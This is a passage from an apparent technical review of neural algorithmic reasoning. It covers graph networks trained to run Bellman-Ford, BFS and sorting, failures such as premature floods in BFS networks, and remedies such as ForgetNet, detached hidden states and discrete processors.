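The extra connections here were part of the working solution. The early network may have spread each distance over several neurons, which the penalty gradually reduced to one. By contrast, in other studies of networks that learn algorithms, the penalty eventually removes leftover circuits that had memorised examples or followed crude rules.

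The network thus reached good accuracy on large graphs before it took the form that the theorem covers. The 73-connection circuit may already have run a redundant version of Bellman-Ford, but its accuracy doesn't prove this. Stopping training at epoch 1,000 would have produced an equally accurate network that was much harder to interpret.

### How much the design supplied

Training had much less to do than learn an algorithm from scratch. The Bellman-Ford update uses an addition and a minimum, and the minimum was built into the network's design. The design also had two rounds, matching the two steps of the target, and the input included the correct starting distances. Training had to find the addition, keep the two rounds on a consistent scale and stop the network from using thousands of other connections.

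An earlier version of the experiment shows what happened when the design supplied a little less. The graphs had no edges from nodes to themselves, so the minimum covered only a node's neighbours and left out its own current distance. The update network had to make that comparison itself, and it learned to do so with the identity

min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y)

where x is the best distance through a neighbour and y is the node's own. If x is 5 and y is 3, the result is 5 − 2 = 3. If x is 3 and y is 5, it is 3 − 0 = 3. The resulting circuit had 17 connections and reached its final form only around epoch 18,000. Training can therefore construct a missing part of the algorithm, at least when the part is this small.

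The compiled networks of the last section started with an exact solution, and further training often made them worse. In the theorem of Nerem and colleagues, by contrast, the penalty gives the exact solution the lowest possible loss. Ordinary hint-free networks on CLRS-30 have no such penalty, predict pointers instead of distances, and run for many more steps. Nerem and colleagues' result proves that training without hints can produce Bellman-Ford, but it is weak evidence that the CLRS-30 networks learn it.

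### Reachability from the distance neuron

The researchers then trained a network of the same design on two tasks at once. Besides the distances, it had to output whether the source could reach each node within two steps, which BFS would determine. A second input marked the source with 1 and every other node with 0. The full network classified every node in the test set correctly.

Its circuit had only 11 connections, and it was almost identical to the circuit for Bellman-Ford alone. The network did not run a separate search. It calculated its answer for BFS as

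output = −0.2927 × n + 2.6463

where n is the value of a neuron that stores the distance. A positive output means "reachable". Unreached nodes keep a very large distance, so they get a strongly negative output.

The output changes sign at n = 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04. A node with a larger n counts as unreachable even if the source is its neighbour. This rule is wrong for BFS, which ignores edge weights.

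The figure 9.04 is in the neuron's own units, which can be any fixed multiple of the true distance, as the 0.8 example showed. *MINAR* does not state the weight that converts this neuron's value into the output distance. If one unit of n equals c units of distance, the cutoff is at a distance of 9.04 × c. With c = 1, the cutoff would lie just above 9, the greatest distance in the main set of training paths. A node at the end of two edges of weight 4 would be classed as reachable, but one at the end of two edges of weight 5 would be wrongly classed as unreachable.

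There is a cutoff at any scale, so multiplying all the edge weights by a large enough number would push reachable nodes past it. Repeating the network to cover longer paths, as Nerem and colleagues did for distances, would do the same once the accumulated distance became too large. The distances themselves could still be correct.

The test graphs did not expose this because they had more nodes than the training graphs but not necessarily longer distances. In a dense graph, extra nodes provide more two-edge routes, so the shortest of them tends to be shorter. *MINAR* describes the shortcut as undetectable even with a large test set of unfamiliar graphs. A small graph with heavy edges would have been a better test.

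The 11 connections alone classified 98.3% of nodes correctly, compared with 100% for the full network, so the remaining connections had some effect. With the circuit removed, the network classified every node as reachable and was still right for 82% of them, because most nodes in the test set are reachable.

### Seven tasks in one network

The second study in *MINAR* is closer to ordinary practice. It trained a single processor with max aggregation on seven tasks, using graphs of 4 to 16 nodes and the SALSA-CLRS software of Minder and colleagues.

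| Task | Accuracy at 16 nodes (%) | Accuracy at 80 nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| DFS | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| Dijkstra | 93.4 | 81.5 |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 81.2 | 48.2 |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8 | 82.6 |
| Articulation points | 94.6 | 97.4 |
| Bridges | 78.7 | 88.2 |

Articulation points are nodes whose removal would disconnect the graph.

*MINAR* doesn't state whether this network trained on hints. The researchers chose tasks whose hints fit the edges of a sparse graph, but the losses they list for circuit discovery don't include one for hints, and they say circuit discovery uses the same loss as training. This suggests that the network trained without hints but doesn't prove it, because Minder and colleagues' software supports training with or without them.

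Each circuit compared contained less than 1% of the processor's 99,712 connections. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped strongly, as did those for DFS, articulation points and bridges. Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford all use edge weights, and the standard methods for finding articulation points and bridges rely on DFS. Shared connections could help explain why training on related tasks together sometimes improves accuracy.

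Overlap between circuits doesn't show what they compute, however. The corrupted inputs for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford all lacked the same information (the source, the node positions and the edge weights), so their circuits might overlap because they use the same inputs. The network also found only 36% of the DFS parents on the larger graphs, so the part its DFS circuit shares with the one for bridges is not a working depth-first search. These circuits are too large to read as a formula, unlike the ten-connection circuit, and *MINAR* does not claim to have found a textbook algorithm in any of them.

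## Networks that fit every hint and still learn the wrong rule

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that hints can fail to expose a wrong rule even when a network fits them perfectly. Hints cover every intermediate state as well as the answer, so they ought to expose a rule like the distance cutoff that the network in *MINAR* used for reachability. Unlike the sorting networks that hardly learned their hints, some of the BFS networks in Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's study reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. On deep, dense graphs, the same networks ran correctly for a number of steps and then marked nodes as reached before the search had reached them, which the study calls a premature flood.

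### A search that finishes too early

Take a chain of seven nodes, S-A-B-C-D-E-F, with the search starting at S.

| After step | Correct search has reached | Network with a premature flood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S |
| 1 | S, A | S, A |
| 2 | S, A, B | S, A, B |
| 3 | S, A, B, C | all seven nodes |
| 4 | S, A, B, C, D | all seven nodes |
| 5 | S, A, B, C, D, E | all seven nodes |
| 6 | all seven nodes | all seven nodes |

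The network marks D one step early, E two steps early and F three steps early. The early marks make no difference at the last step, as in the 2019 BFS tests by Veličković and colleagues.

Whether the parent pointers show the error depends on how the nodes are numbered. The network in this study predicts only the marks, and a fixed procedure works out the parents from when the marks appear. It points each node to its lowest-numbered neighbour among those reached exactly one step earlier, or, if there are none, to its lowest-numbered neighbour overall. In the flood, D's neighbours C and E are marked in the same step as D, so the procedure picks whichever has the lower number. If the numbers rise along the chain from S, D points to C, which is right by luck, but if they fall, D points to E, which is wrong.

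Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore scored the timing separately. Their exact-timing radius is the largest distance d such that, at every distance up to d, the network marks at least 95% of the nodes at the right step. In the example the radius is 3.

The study's main processor flooded when each link of the chain was a clique, a group of nodes all joined to one another, but not on sparse graphs, where nodes have few neighbours.

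### Six networks out of 23

The processor has about 200,000 weights and updates each node with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of the old hidden state to keep. At every step a node receives its own current mark, the average of its neighbours' hidden states, and both the average and the maximum of their encoded marks. The maximum alone is enough for BFS. The marks are the network's own predictions, and a marked node stays marked.

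Each node also receives its degree (the number of its neighbours) divided by eight. BFS doesn't need the degree, and the SALSA-CLRS baselines don't include it, but it is a common input to graph networks.

The hardest test graphs were chains of 64 cliques of 16 nodes each, with two random edges joining each clique to the next. The farthest node was 77 hops from the source on average. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also built sparse mazes in which the farthest node was about 400 hops away.

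They trained 23 networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 23 found every parent in the largest mazes. On the chains of 32 and 64 cliques, 17 were perfect and six flooded. None of the six marked a node late, but on the longest chains they marked between 22% and 92% of the nodes early. Their exact-timing radii were 5, 11, 16, 19, 24 and 25 hops, on graphs that extend to 108 hops.

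### Why the hints allow it

The training graphs are small, and 99% are at most five hops deep. After step five, the search reaches only 156 more of their 61,200 nodes. From then on, nearly every correct mark is "reached", so a hidden state that drifts towards "reached" adds almost nothing to the training loss.

High degrees are just as rare. About 99% of the training nodes have a degree of 11 or less, and only one has a degree of 15. In the chains of 16-node cliques, every node has a degree of at least 15. So the hints constrain the hidden state over a few steps at ordinary degrees, but hardly at all over many steps at high degrees.

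Depth alone does not cause the flood. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi built chains from cliques of four or eight nodes, all six networks got every node right, even though the farthest nodes were 68 and 83 hops away on average.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call training underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, then determines which network results. The BFS experiment fits this description closely, since the 17 good networks and the six bad ones differ only in their seed. It also shows that adding targets for every step doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity, because all the targets come from the same small graphs.

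*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) proves that such bad solutions exist for graph networks. The proof covers tasks where large graphs contain local neighbourhoods that never occur in the small training graphs, for example because nodes have more neighbours. Some setting of the weights then gives the right answer for every neighbourhood in the training graphs and wrong answers for the new ones. The proof constructs these weights by hand, so it doesn't show how often training produces them. In the BFS experiment, ordinary training produced such a solution in about a quarter of its runs.

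### Resetting the hidden state

A flood could come from the hidden state or from a fault in how the network updates its marks. To find out which, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi reset the hidden state to zero, but not the marks, every four steps while the trained network was running. The reset should not harm a correct BFS network, because the marks and the graph contain everything the search needs. If the flood builds up in the hidden state, the reset should prevent it.

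The reset repaired five of the six networks completely. The sixth flooded by step five, too soon for a reset every four steps to help. None of the networks that already worked lost accuracy. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers had chosen a different reset period for each network after seeing when it flooded, so they repeated the test with one period fixed in advance.

### Changing the degree input

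The next test replaced the degree input at every node with a typical value, 1.0. This should stop the flood if the unusual input causes it, but have no effect if the cause is the graph's density, which also changes the messages a node receives. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi wrote down their predictions beforehand, giving a 50% chance that the change would have no effect and a 30% chance that it would stop the flood.

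The overwriting, called a clamp, fixed all six. It also fixed a milder problem on random graphs of 800 nodes, which are dense but only about four hops deep. On these graphs, networks trained in the ordinary way found 65% of the parents without the clamp and all of them with it.

Raising the input had the opposite effect. With the input set to 1.6 everywhere, one of the six networks flooded after 48 steps. It flooded after 16 steps at 1.9, four at 2.5 and two at 3.0. In a maze, where the true input is about 0.25, setting it to 1.9 made all six networks flood. A high input is therefore enough to cause the failure, even when the actual density is low.

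Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi examined six networks that passed the benchmark, and five of them also flooded once the input was high enough, at values from 2.2 to 2.9. The six bad networks began to flood between 1.4 and 2.0. The seeds seem to differ more in where the threshold lies than in whether there is one.

### Counting steps or drifting

A hidden state could produce a flood after a fixed number of steps in two ways. It could count the steps and trigger the flood at a certain count when the degree input is high. Or the high input could push the state a little further at each step until the decoder classifies it as "reached". Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) had already worried about counting in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They designed a training method to discourage it but did not measure whether it happened.

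The **switch** test holds the degree input at 1.0 for the first k steps and then restores the true value. Let t* be the step at which the network normally floods. A network that counts has kept counting during the first k steps, so it should flood at step t* or, if that has already passed, at step k + 1. If the state drifts only under the high input, the first k steps don't move it, and the flood should come at step k + t*. For a network that normally floods at step 16, the median results were:

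| Steps at the typical input | Counting predicts | Drift predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| 32 | 33 | 48 | 40 |

The **transplant** test starts a new run with the true degrees but gives the nodes hidden states from step k of a run at the typical input. If the states count steps, they already hold a count of k, so the flood should come k steps sooner. If they drift, it should come at the usual time. As a check, the researchers also transplanted states from a run with the true degrees. The flood should then come earlier under either explanation, and it did in all six networks.

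Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi scored each network from 0, if its timing exactly matched the prediction from drift, to 1, if it exactly matched the prediction from counting. They had decided in advance to classify networks as counting at 0.75 or above and as drifting at 0.25 or below. None were classified as counting, three were classified as drifting, and three fell in between. The highest score on either test was 0.44. The network in the table scored 0.27 on the switch test, just above the cutoff for drifting.

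The intermediate scores suggest that the state also moves under a typical input, but more slowly. A further measurement supports this. The researchers looked at nodes that the search could not yet have influenced, and fed in the correct marks so that earlier mistakes had no effect. The score for "reached" at these nodes climbed steadily with the input at 1.9, and at most a fifth as much at the typical input. The tests do not rule out a small counting component, and they do not identify which part of the hidden state is moving.

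### Floods in the benchmark's own networks

The researchers had added the degree input themselves, so the flood might have been peculiar to their processor. To check this, they trained the three SALSA-CLRS baselines, GIN, PGN and RecGNN, with the benchmark's own code and hints. These networks take no degree input, aggregate with a maximum and never feed their predictions back, so they should hardly ever flood if the explanation above covered every flood. The researchers predicted at most one case for each design.

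Among the networks that timed at least 99% of the marks correctly on 16-node random graphs, three of seven GINs, one of ten PGNs and none of the eight RecGNNs flooded. On the longest chains of cliques, the three GINs typically made their first early mark at steps 18, 39 and 94 respectively, and the PGN at step 28. The typical steps were the same in the largest mazes. A flood that starts at the same step on sparse and dense graphs looks much more like counting, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not run the switch or transplant tests on these networks.

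The benchmark's searches are seldom long enough to show this. Even at 1,600 nodes, a search takes only about five steps on its random graphs and ten on its small-world graphs. On Delaunay graphs of that size, a search takes 23 steps on average, and the GIN that floods at step 18 flooded on 199 of the 200 graphs tested. Minder and colleagues had already reported poor accuracy on these graphs, but those networks were trained without hints, and flooding in one seed could not explain low scores in all three designs.

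The experiment revealed another failure. The baselines predict parents with a separate output decoder. On the longest chains, all eight RecGNNs timed their marks almost perfectly, so they had carried out the search correctly as far as the hint showed. Yet they named only 48% of the parents correctly on average, compared with 19% for choosing each node's lowest-numbered neighbour.

### Sums instead of means

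A high degree can affect a network even when degree is not an input, because a sum over neighbours grows with their number and so carries the same information. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the degree input from their processor and replaced its two averages with sums. All 23 networks were perfect on the deep chains with averages, but 15 of 23 failed with sums. Some flooded, while others did the opposite, marking nodes late or never.

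*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) had also reported that, on shortest paths, networks extrapolate well when they take a minimum over neighbours but not when they take a sum. Averages did badly on large graphs in the 2019 experiments of Veličković and colleagues, but this processor also receives the maximum of its neighbours' marks, so the search doesn't have to rely on the averages.

The size of the sums explains only some of the failures. A node in these chains adds up 15 to 18 neighbours, against a median of five in training. The researchers scaled both sums down to the equivalent of five neighbours in the 25 failed networks that used sums, including ten trained by the alternative method described below, and this repaired 17 of them. Switch test results for the flooding networks among the 25 were also mixed, as four counted, three drifted and four lay in between.

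### Remedies for the flood

One remedy is to detach the hidden state between steps during training. Normally, an error at step 5 also changes what the network learns to store in steps 1 to 4. With the hidden state detached, the next step still receives its values, but no gradient passes back through them. Each step's loss then trains only that step's computation, though all steps share the same weights.

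The table gives the number of networks, out of 23, that found every parent on the chains of 32 and 64 cliques.

| Change to the processor or training data | Ordinary training | State detached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 23 |
| Degree input removed | 23 | 23 |
| 200 dense graphs added | 23 | 23 |
| 2,000 deep, sparse grids added | 22 | 23 |
| Sums, no degree input | 8 | 13 |
| Residual update | 0 | 0 |
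| Residual update, no degree input | 15 | 19 |
| Residual update, 200 dense graphs added | 22 | 23 |

Instead of using the GRU's gate, a residual update adds the new message to the old state and normalises the result. Under ordinary training, it causes floods that begin at step two or three and continue despite the resets. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi have no explanation for these floods.

Removing the degree input is the simplest fix, but unlike adding dense graphs, it requires knowing that the algorithm doesn't need that input. The 200 dense graphs were chains of eight cliques, up to 15 hops deep. A set of 2,000 chains of four cliques worked as well, although none was deeper than the deepest original training graph.

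The shorter chains have higher degrees than the original set, but they also contain many more nodes that the search reaches after step five (13,789 compared with 156), so that result does not establish that density matters and depth doesn't. The grids, which are deep and sparse, cut the failures from six to one. They did not help on the dense 800-node random graphs, where the networks trained in the ordinary way found only 44% of the parents.

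### How strong the case for detaching is

Detaching the state prevented all six floods in the original processor, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Only the six seeds whose outcome changed can distinguish the two training methods. If the method made no difference, the chance that all six would change in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. This was one of eight main comparisons, and Holm's correction for multiple comparisons raises the figure to 16%. The researchers also chose these eight comparisons after seeing the results.

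Three comparisons still hold after the correction. Sums do worse than averages under both training methods, and detached networks find more parents on the 800-node random graphs (80% against 65%). The correction does not cover the resets and clamps because they change one thing in an already trained network, so each network is its own control.

The limits of detaching are clearer than its benefits. Detaching did not fix the residual update, and with sums the improvement from eight perfect networks to 13 could easily be chance. The three detached networks that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi probed also flooded at inputs of 2.2 or more. The researchers had said in advance that this result would refute the idea that detaching protects a network. When gradients could cross even one boundary between steps, failures returned in seven of 23 seeds.

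Suleymanzade, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Looped Flows*, had suggested why detaching might help. Their networks solve puzzles by repeatedly cleaning up a noisy version of the solution. Every training step mixes the same noise and solution in different proportions, so a network that stored an earlier mixture could subtract the noise and recover the solution without solving the puzzle. They conjecture that this shortcut is hard to learn when no gradient passes between steps, because the loss at a later step then cannot influence what an earlier step learns to store.

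The original BFS processor fits that conjecture, but the versions with sums and residual updates show that the protection is not general. The two failures also differ, because the shortcut with the noise depends on an earlier step storing something useful for later, whereas a flood does not lower any training loss.

Detaching suits BFS with hints because each step has its own target and the marks already contain everything the next step needs. In hint-free training, the network would learn only from the last step. Networks like those of Suleymanzade and colleagues avoid this by predicting the final solution at every step, but this provides little training signal for making early steps useful to later ones.

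### Overthinking

The flood resembles a problem that Bansal and colleagues called overthinking, in which a recurrent network's answers get worse when it runs for many more steps than in training. They proposed two remedies, recall and progressive loss. Progressive loss runs the network for a random number of steps without gradients, then trains it to continue from there, so that its behaviour cannot depend on the step number. With both remedies, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes.

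Neither remedy solves the BFS problem. The processor already has recall, and receiving the degree again at every step pushes its state towards the flood. Floods still occurred in five of 23 networks with the progressive loss, compared with six without it.

The networks also differ in how they handle errors. When Bansal and colleagues replaced a network's hidden features halfway through with those from another maze, the network recovered and solved the maze it was originally given. The BFS processor cannot remove a mark, so it cannot correct a wrong step.

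Starting training from random hidden states worked better and left one flood in 23, but it lowered accuracy on the dense 800-node graphs by four to seven points. The idea comes from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022), which found that networks do better on hard problems if they settle into the same final behaviour from any starting point. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) similarly attributes language models' failures on long texts to the hidden state reaching values that it never had in training.

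Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) state in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* that extra steps cannot change the answer if the total distance the hidden state still has to move is smaller than its distance from the point where the decoder's answer changes. To encourage this condition, they penalised movement in the last training step. Without the penalty, accuracy on Sudoku puzzles harder than those in training fell from 34% to 3%. In a flood, the states of nodes far from the source keep moving until they cross the point where the answer changes. Mohsenvand describes a similar drift in DFS, where the margin between the right parent and a wrong one shrinks deeper in the search tree.

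Nobody has tried the penalty on the flooding BFS networks. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested a more drastic change. They set the hidden state to zero before every step, in both training and use, much as ForgetNet does, so only the marks carried the search's progress from one step to the next. All 23 networks were then perfect on the deep chains and the mazes.

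## Restricting what the network carries between steps

An ordinary processor carries far more information between steps than the marks that were enough for Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's BFS. On a graph of 16 nodes, BFS stores a mark and a parent pointer at each node, which together take five bits. A hidden state of 128 numbers, at the usual 32 bits each, takes 4,096 bits, and the hint loss doesn't constrain most of them.

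Spare capacity lets a network depart from the algorithm's trace in two ways. The network can carry information that the algorithm wouldn't have yet, like the sorted lists that Mylonas and Spyropoulos decoded from the insertion-sort baseline after a few steps. It can also carry the right information imprecisely, so that small errors build up over a long run, as in many of the floods. Researchers have tried to prevent both by removing the hidden state or by allowing it only a few possible values.

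### ForgetNet

Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the hidden state carried over from earlier steps in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. They argue that algorithms have the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current one, not on how the algorithm reached it. In the CLRS trace of insertion sort, for example, the current order and the markers are enough to determine the next insertion. They also hold that the hints contain the complete state in every CLRS-30 task. If so, a hidden state from earlier steps is redundant and gives the network irrelevant details to overfit.

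The change to the processor P is small:

- standard network: new h = P(encoded inputs and hints, old h)
- ForgetNet: new h = P(encoded inputs and hints)

ForgetNet can carry information from one step to the next only by passing it through the hint decoder and back through the encoder. It beat an otherwise identical baseline on 23 of the 30 tasks, with ten training runs per task.

| Task | Baseline (%) | ForgetNet (%) | G-ForgetNet (%) |
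|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 30 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 82.9 |
| DFS | 30.3 | 97.1 | 74.3 |
| Insertion sort | 70.6 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Bubble sort | 61.9 | 75.1 | 83.2 |
| Bellman-Ford | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0 | 38.1 | 56.3 |
| Naive string matching | 80.3 | 62.2 | 97.0 |

DFS alone accounts for about two fifths of ForgetNet's average gain. This fits the Markov argument well, because the DFS hints in CLRS-30 give every node its own copy of the variables, so the network needs to carry little else between steps.

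The drops in performance on Floyd-Warshall and string matching seem to come from training. At step 2, ForgetNet receives only its own predictions from step 1, and early in training most of these are wrong. The loss at step 2 then trains the processor to get from a wrong state to a right one, which is not a step of the algorithm. A hidden state lets the network bypass the bad predictions, because it connects the original input to the step-2 target through two applications of the processor.

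G-ForgetNet, the gated variant, keeps this connection during training and then closes it. A small network computes a gate g between 0 and 1 for every coordinate of the hidden state, and the processor receives g × h instead of h. The loss at each step becomes

L_t = hint loss + λ × Σ_v ‖g_v‖

where the second term penalises open gates and λ is a weight chosen separately for each algorithm. On Floyd-Warshall, the size of the gated hidden state fell almost to zero during training, while the baseline's stayed roughly constant. Without the penalty it fell but did not reach zero, and accuracy was lower, though still above the baseline's.

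G-ForgetNet beat the baseline on all 30 tasks and beat ForgetNet on 26. On DFS, however, it scored 23 points lower than ForgetNet, even though the two designs would perform the same kind of computation at the end of training if the gate had really closed. G-ForgetNet may have learned something different while the gate was open. The gate may also open again on larger graphs, since Bohde and colleagues measured it on validation inputs of 16 nodes.

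The Markov argument holds only if the hints are complete, and the redesigned DFS hints of Jürß and colleagues are not. It also requires a loss on the hints, because without one the decoded values would have no fixed meaning and the network could use them to store arbitrary information.

Even with complete hints, ForgetNet may score well without following the trace, because its last step receives the original list again along with the predicted hints and could in principle sort it in one round. Its 95% on insertion sort could come from the hints, the input or both. Feeding false hints into the last step would show which. ForgetNet also feeds back probabilities, as the network of Ibarz and colleagues does, so small errors can still pass from step to step.

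### States from a fixed list

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) restricts the values the network carries between steps by requiring it to put each node and edge into one of a fixed number of states after every step. During training, the choice is soft at first and becomes sharper as a temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01. After training, the network takes the highest-scoring state, so an error disappears unless it is large enough to change the choice.

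Yandex Research's web summary of *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning* uses BFS as its example. Each node is either discovered or not, and each edge is either a parent pointer or not. At the start, only the source is discovered.

The second restriction is hard attention, in which each node scores its neighbours and receives a message only from the one with the highest score. Ordinary attention mixes all the messages, and the mixture changes with the size of the graph. If the right neighbour scores 5 points above all the others, it gets 91% of the weight when there are 15 others, but 8% when there are 1,599. Under hard attention it gets all the weight in both cases.

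Edge weights and position numbers don't fit into a short list of states, since they can take any value. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore keep these numbers separate from the states. The network uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states are equally good, by flagging the edge with the smallest or largest number. In the five-node BFS example, this flag makes D choose B over C. The position number affects which message D receives but is not part of the message.

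That is enough for BFS, but shortest paths also require new numbers. A separate module produces them:

- new s_v = inc + keep × s_v + Σ_u push × s_uv
- new s_uv = inc + keep × s_uv + push × s_u

Here s_v is the number at node v, and s_uv is the number on the edge from u to v. Each inc, keep and push is a 0-or-1 switch that depends only on the state of its node or edge. The network therefore learns when to copy or add numbers, but the addition itself is built in.

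The three-node graph from the first section shows how this could work in Dijkstra's algorithm. When the algorithm selects b, whose distance is 1, the push switch at b adds that distance to the weight of 2 on the edge from b to a, so the edge now holds 3. The edge from s to a already holds 0 + 5 = 5. Node a copies the smaller number, so its distance becomes 3. The sum is as exact as in ordinary code, which avoids the blurred distances that made Mirjanić and colleagues' networks confuse routes of similar length.

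### Perfect scores with hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network with hints on the six SALSA-CLRS tasks, using graphs of at most 16 nodes. They changed some of the hints slightly, for example by removing the DFS hints that describe the graph as a whole. Training took 1,000 steps and less than an hour on one graphics processor.

Discrete processors trained on one task each scored 100% in all five training runs at every size up to 1,600 nodes, both on individual nodes and on whole graphs. A single discrete processor trained on all six tasks together also scored 100%. The hint-trained pointer graph network gave 98.5% of nodes the right BFS parent at 1,600 nodes but got no graph entirely right. On DFS, it found 23% of the parents.

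Training used teacher forcing throughout. Teacher forcing does less harm here than in continuous networks, because a discrete state can't be slightly wrong. If the network predicts the right state, the next step receives exactly what it received in training.

When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the discretisation but kept the rest of the processor, the model did no better than the baselines on any task. The separate handling of numbers therefore can't explain the perfect scores by itself. The researchers could not test discretisation without that separate handling, because discretising everything would destroy the edge weights.

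The restrictions also limit what the network can do in one step. Under hard attention, for instance, a node needs several steps to average its neighbours' values. Some CLRS-30 hints change in ways that this design cannot reproduce in a single step. The results cover six tasks, while CLRS-30 has thirty.

### Proving correctness by checking every case

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could also prove their networks correct on every graph, by checking a finite number of cases. A node's next state depends only on its current state and on the one message it receives, and that message depends only on discrete states. In the BFS example, this leaves four cases for the nodes:

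| Current state of the node | State of the chosen neighbour | Correct next state |
|---|---|---|
| Not discovered | Not discovered | Not discovered |
| Not discovered | Discovered | Discovered |
| Discovered | Not discovered | Discovered |
| Discovered | Discovered | Discovered |

Anyone can feed these cases into the trained network and compare its output with the last column. The edge states and the attention need similar checks. An undiscovered node must always attend to a discovered neighbour over an undiscovered one, and the flag for the best number must raise the score for every pair of states, so that it breaks ties in the right direction.

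If all the checks succeed, the states are correct after any number of steps, by induction, because the starting states are correct and each step turns correct states into correct states. The argument applies to graphs of any size, since a larger graph has more nodes but no new cases. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks by hand in this way and confirmed that the networks execute the reference algorithms on any graph, whatever its size.

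This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than any of the tests in earlier sections. It covers untested inputs. It also shows that the states produce the answer, because the network carries only the states and the numbers from step to step, and the states control how the numbers are updated. A flood of the kind that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found would need a hidden value that drifts from "not reached" towards "reached", and the states here have no value between the two.

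The proof applies to one set of trained weights at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that the next training run will succeed, although Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found training quite robust to changes in its settings. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic on the numbers, as textbook proofs of Dijkstra's algorithm do.

### The same network without hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train discrete networks on final answers alone, but only for BFS, which suits message passing, takes few steps and needs few states. Without hints, nothing determines how many states the network should have, so they searched over that number as well as the sizes of the training graphs, the temperature schedule and the length of training.

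No network reached a perfect score even on the validation graphs. Discretisation evidently makes hint-free training harder, since continuous networks learn BFS almost perfectly from answers alone, at least on the benchmark's dense graphs.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then found that the best networks tended to use their k node states as distance labels, with one label for nodes one edge from the source, another for nodes two edges away, and so on. Beyond distance k, the states no longer changed as BFS requires, and most of the correct parent pointers were in the first k layers. On the seven-node chain S-A-B-C-D-E-F, a network with four states would therefore be unreliable from E onwards.

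The networks had found part of BFS, since they explored outwards from the source layer by layer. But they labelled nodes by distance, whereas the reference algorithm records only whether the search has reached a node and, when it does, the node's parent. The same two node states are therefore enough for a graph of any depth, while a finite set of distance labels can't cover a graph with more layers than labels.

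Training on the answer alone may favour distance labels because its only targets come after the last step. By then, a network that uses only two node states has given every node in a connected graph the same mark, so it must have set each correct pointer at the right moment and preserved it. A network with distance labels can compute the parents afterwards, by pointing each node to its lowest-numbered neighbour in the previous layer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did not test this explanation.

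They think that a network with enough states might get a perfect validation score but still fail on graphs deeper than those in training. They therefore propose looking for a perfect score with as few states as possible. They argue that if a network with two node states and two edge states is perfect on sufficiently varied validation graphs, it must be correct on all graphs. It has so few possible transitions that varied graphs use all of them, and a wrong one would cause an error. With many states, some transitions may never occur in validation.

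This resembles the sparsity penalty of Nerem and colleagues, which also favors the general algorithm over other ways to fit small graphs. Gradient descent came close to the exact solution in their case, but no training run has yet found the two-state solution for discrete BFS without hints.

### Insertion sort with six states

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the discrete approach to insertion sort. Their Discrete Neural Insertion Sort places the elements in a chain where each position exchanges messages only with its two neighbours, plus one extra node described below. Values can move only one position per step, so the network cannot learn to sort in a single round. It follows the textbook algorithm, one swap at a time, instead of the condensed CLRS trace.

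Each position has one of six states. State j marks the element whose turn it is, k follows the value being inserted as it moves left, and i marks the position just left of k. A fourth state, next_j, marks the position whose turn comes next. The remaining two are for a position that is both j and k, and for one with no role. The following steps insert the 3 into the list 2, 4, 5, 3, 1:

| List before the step | States, from left to right | Comparison |
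|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | –, –, i, j and k, next_j | 5 > 3, so swap |
| 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 | –, i, k, j, next_j | 4 > 3, so swap |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | i, k, –, j, next_j | 2 < 3, so stop |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | –, –, –, i, j and k | 5 > 1, so swap |

The network doesn't have to learn to compare numbers, because every edge carries a bit that gives the result of the comparison. It learns when neighbours should swap values and how the states change.

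Most state changes depend only on nearby positions, but those at the end of an insertion can depend on distant ones. In the third row, the comparison that ends the insertion takes place at the left end of the list, and the last position must change from next_j to j and k in response. Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a virtual node that collects information from all the edges and sends a summary to every position. They trained this node to predict whether the current insertion continues or stops.

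After training on lists of 16 elements, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 elements, and all its intermediate states were correct. During these tests it ran on its own predictions, and the algorithm takes about 70 steps to sort a random list of 16 and about 4,200 to sort a random list of 128. Even a slightly unreliable rule would have failed somewhere in runs of that length.

This is still a test result, not a proof for all lengths. The virtual node uses ordinary attention over all the edges, so its summary is a mixture that can change with the length of the list. Checking a finite table of cases is therefore not enough for a proof, although it was enough for the hard-attention networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova.

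### One missing target

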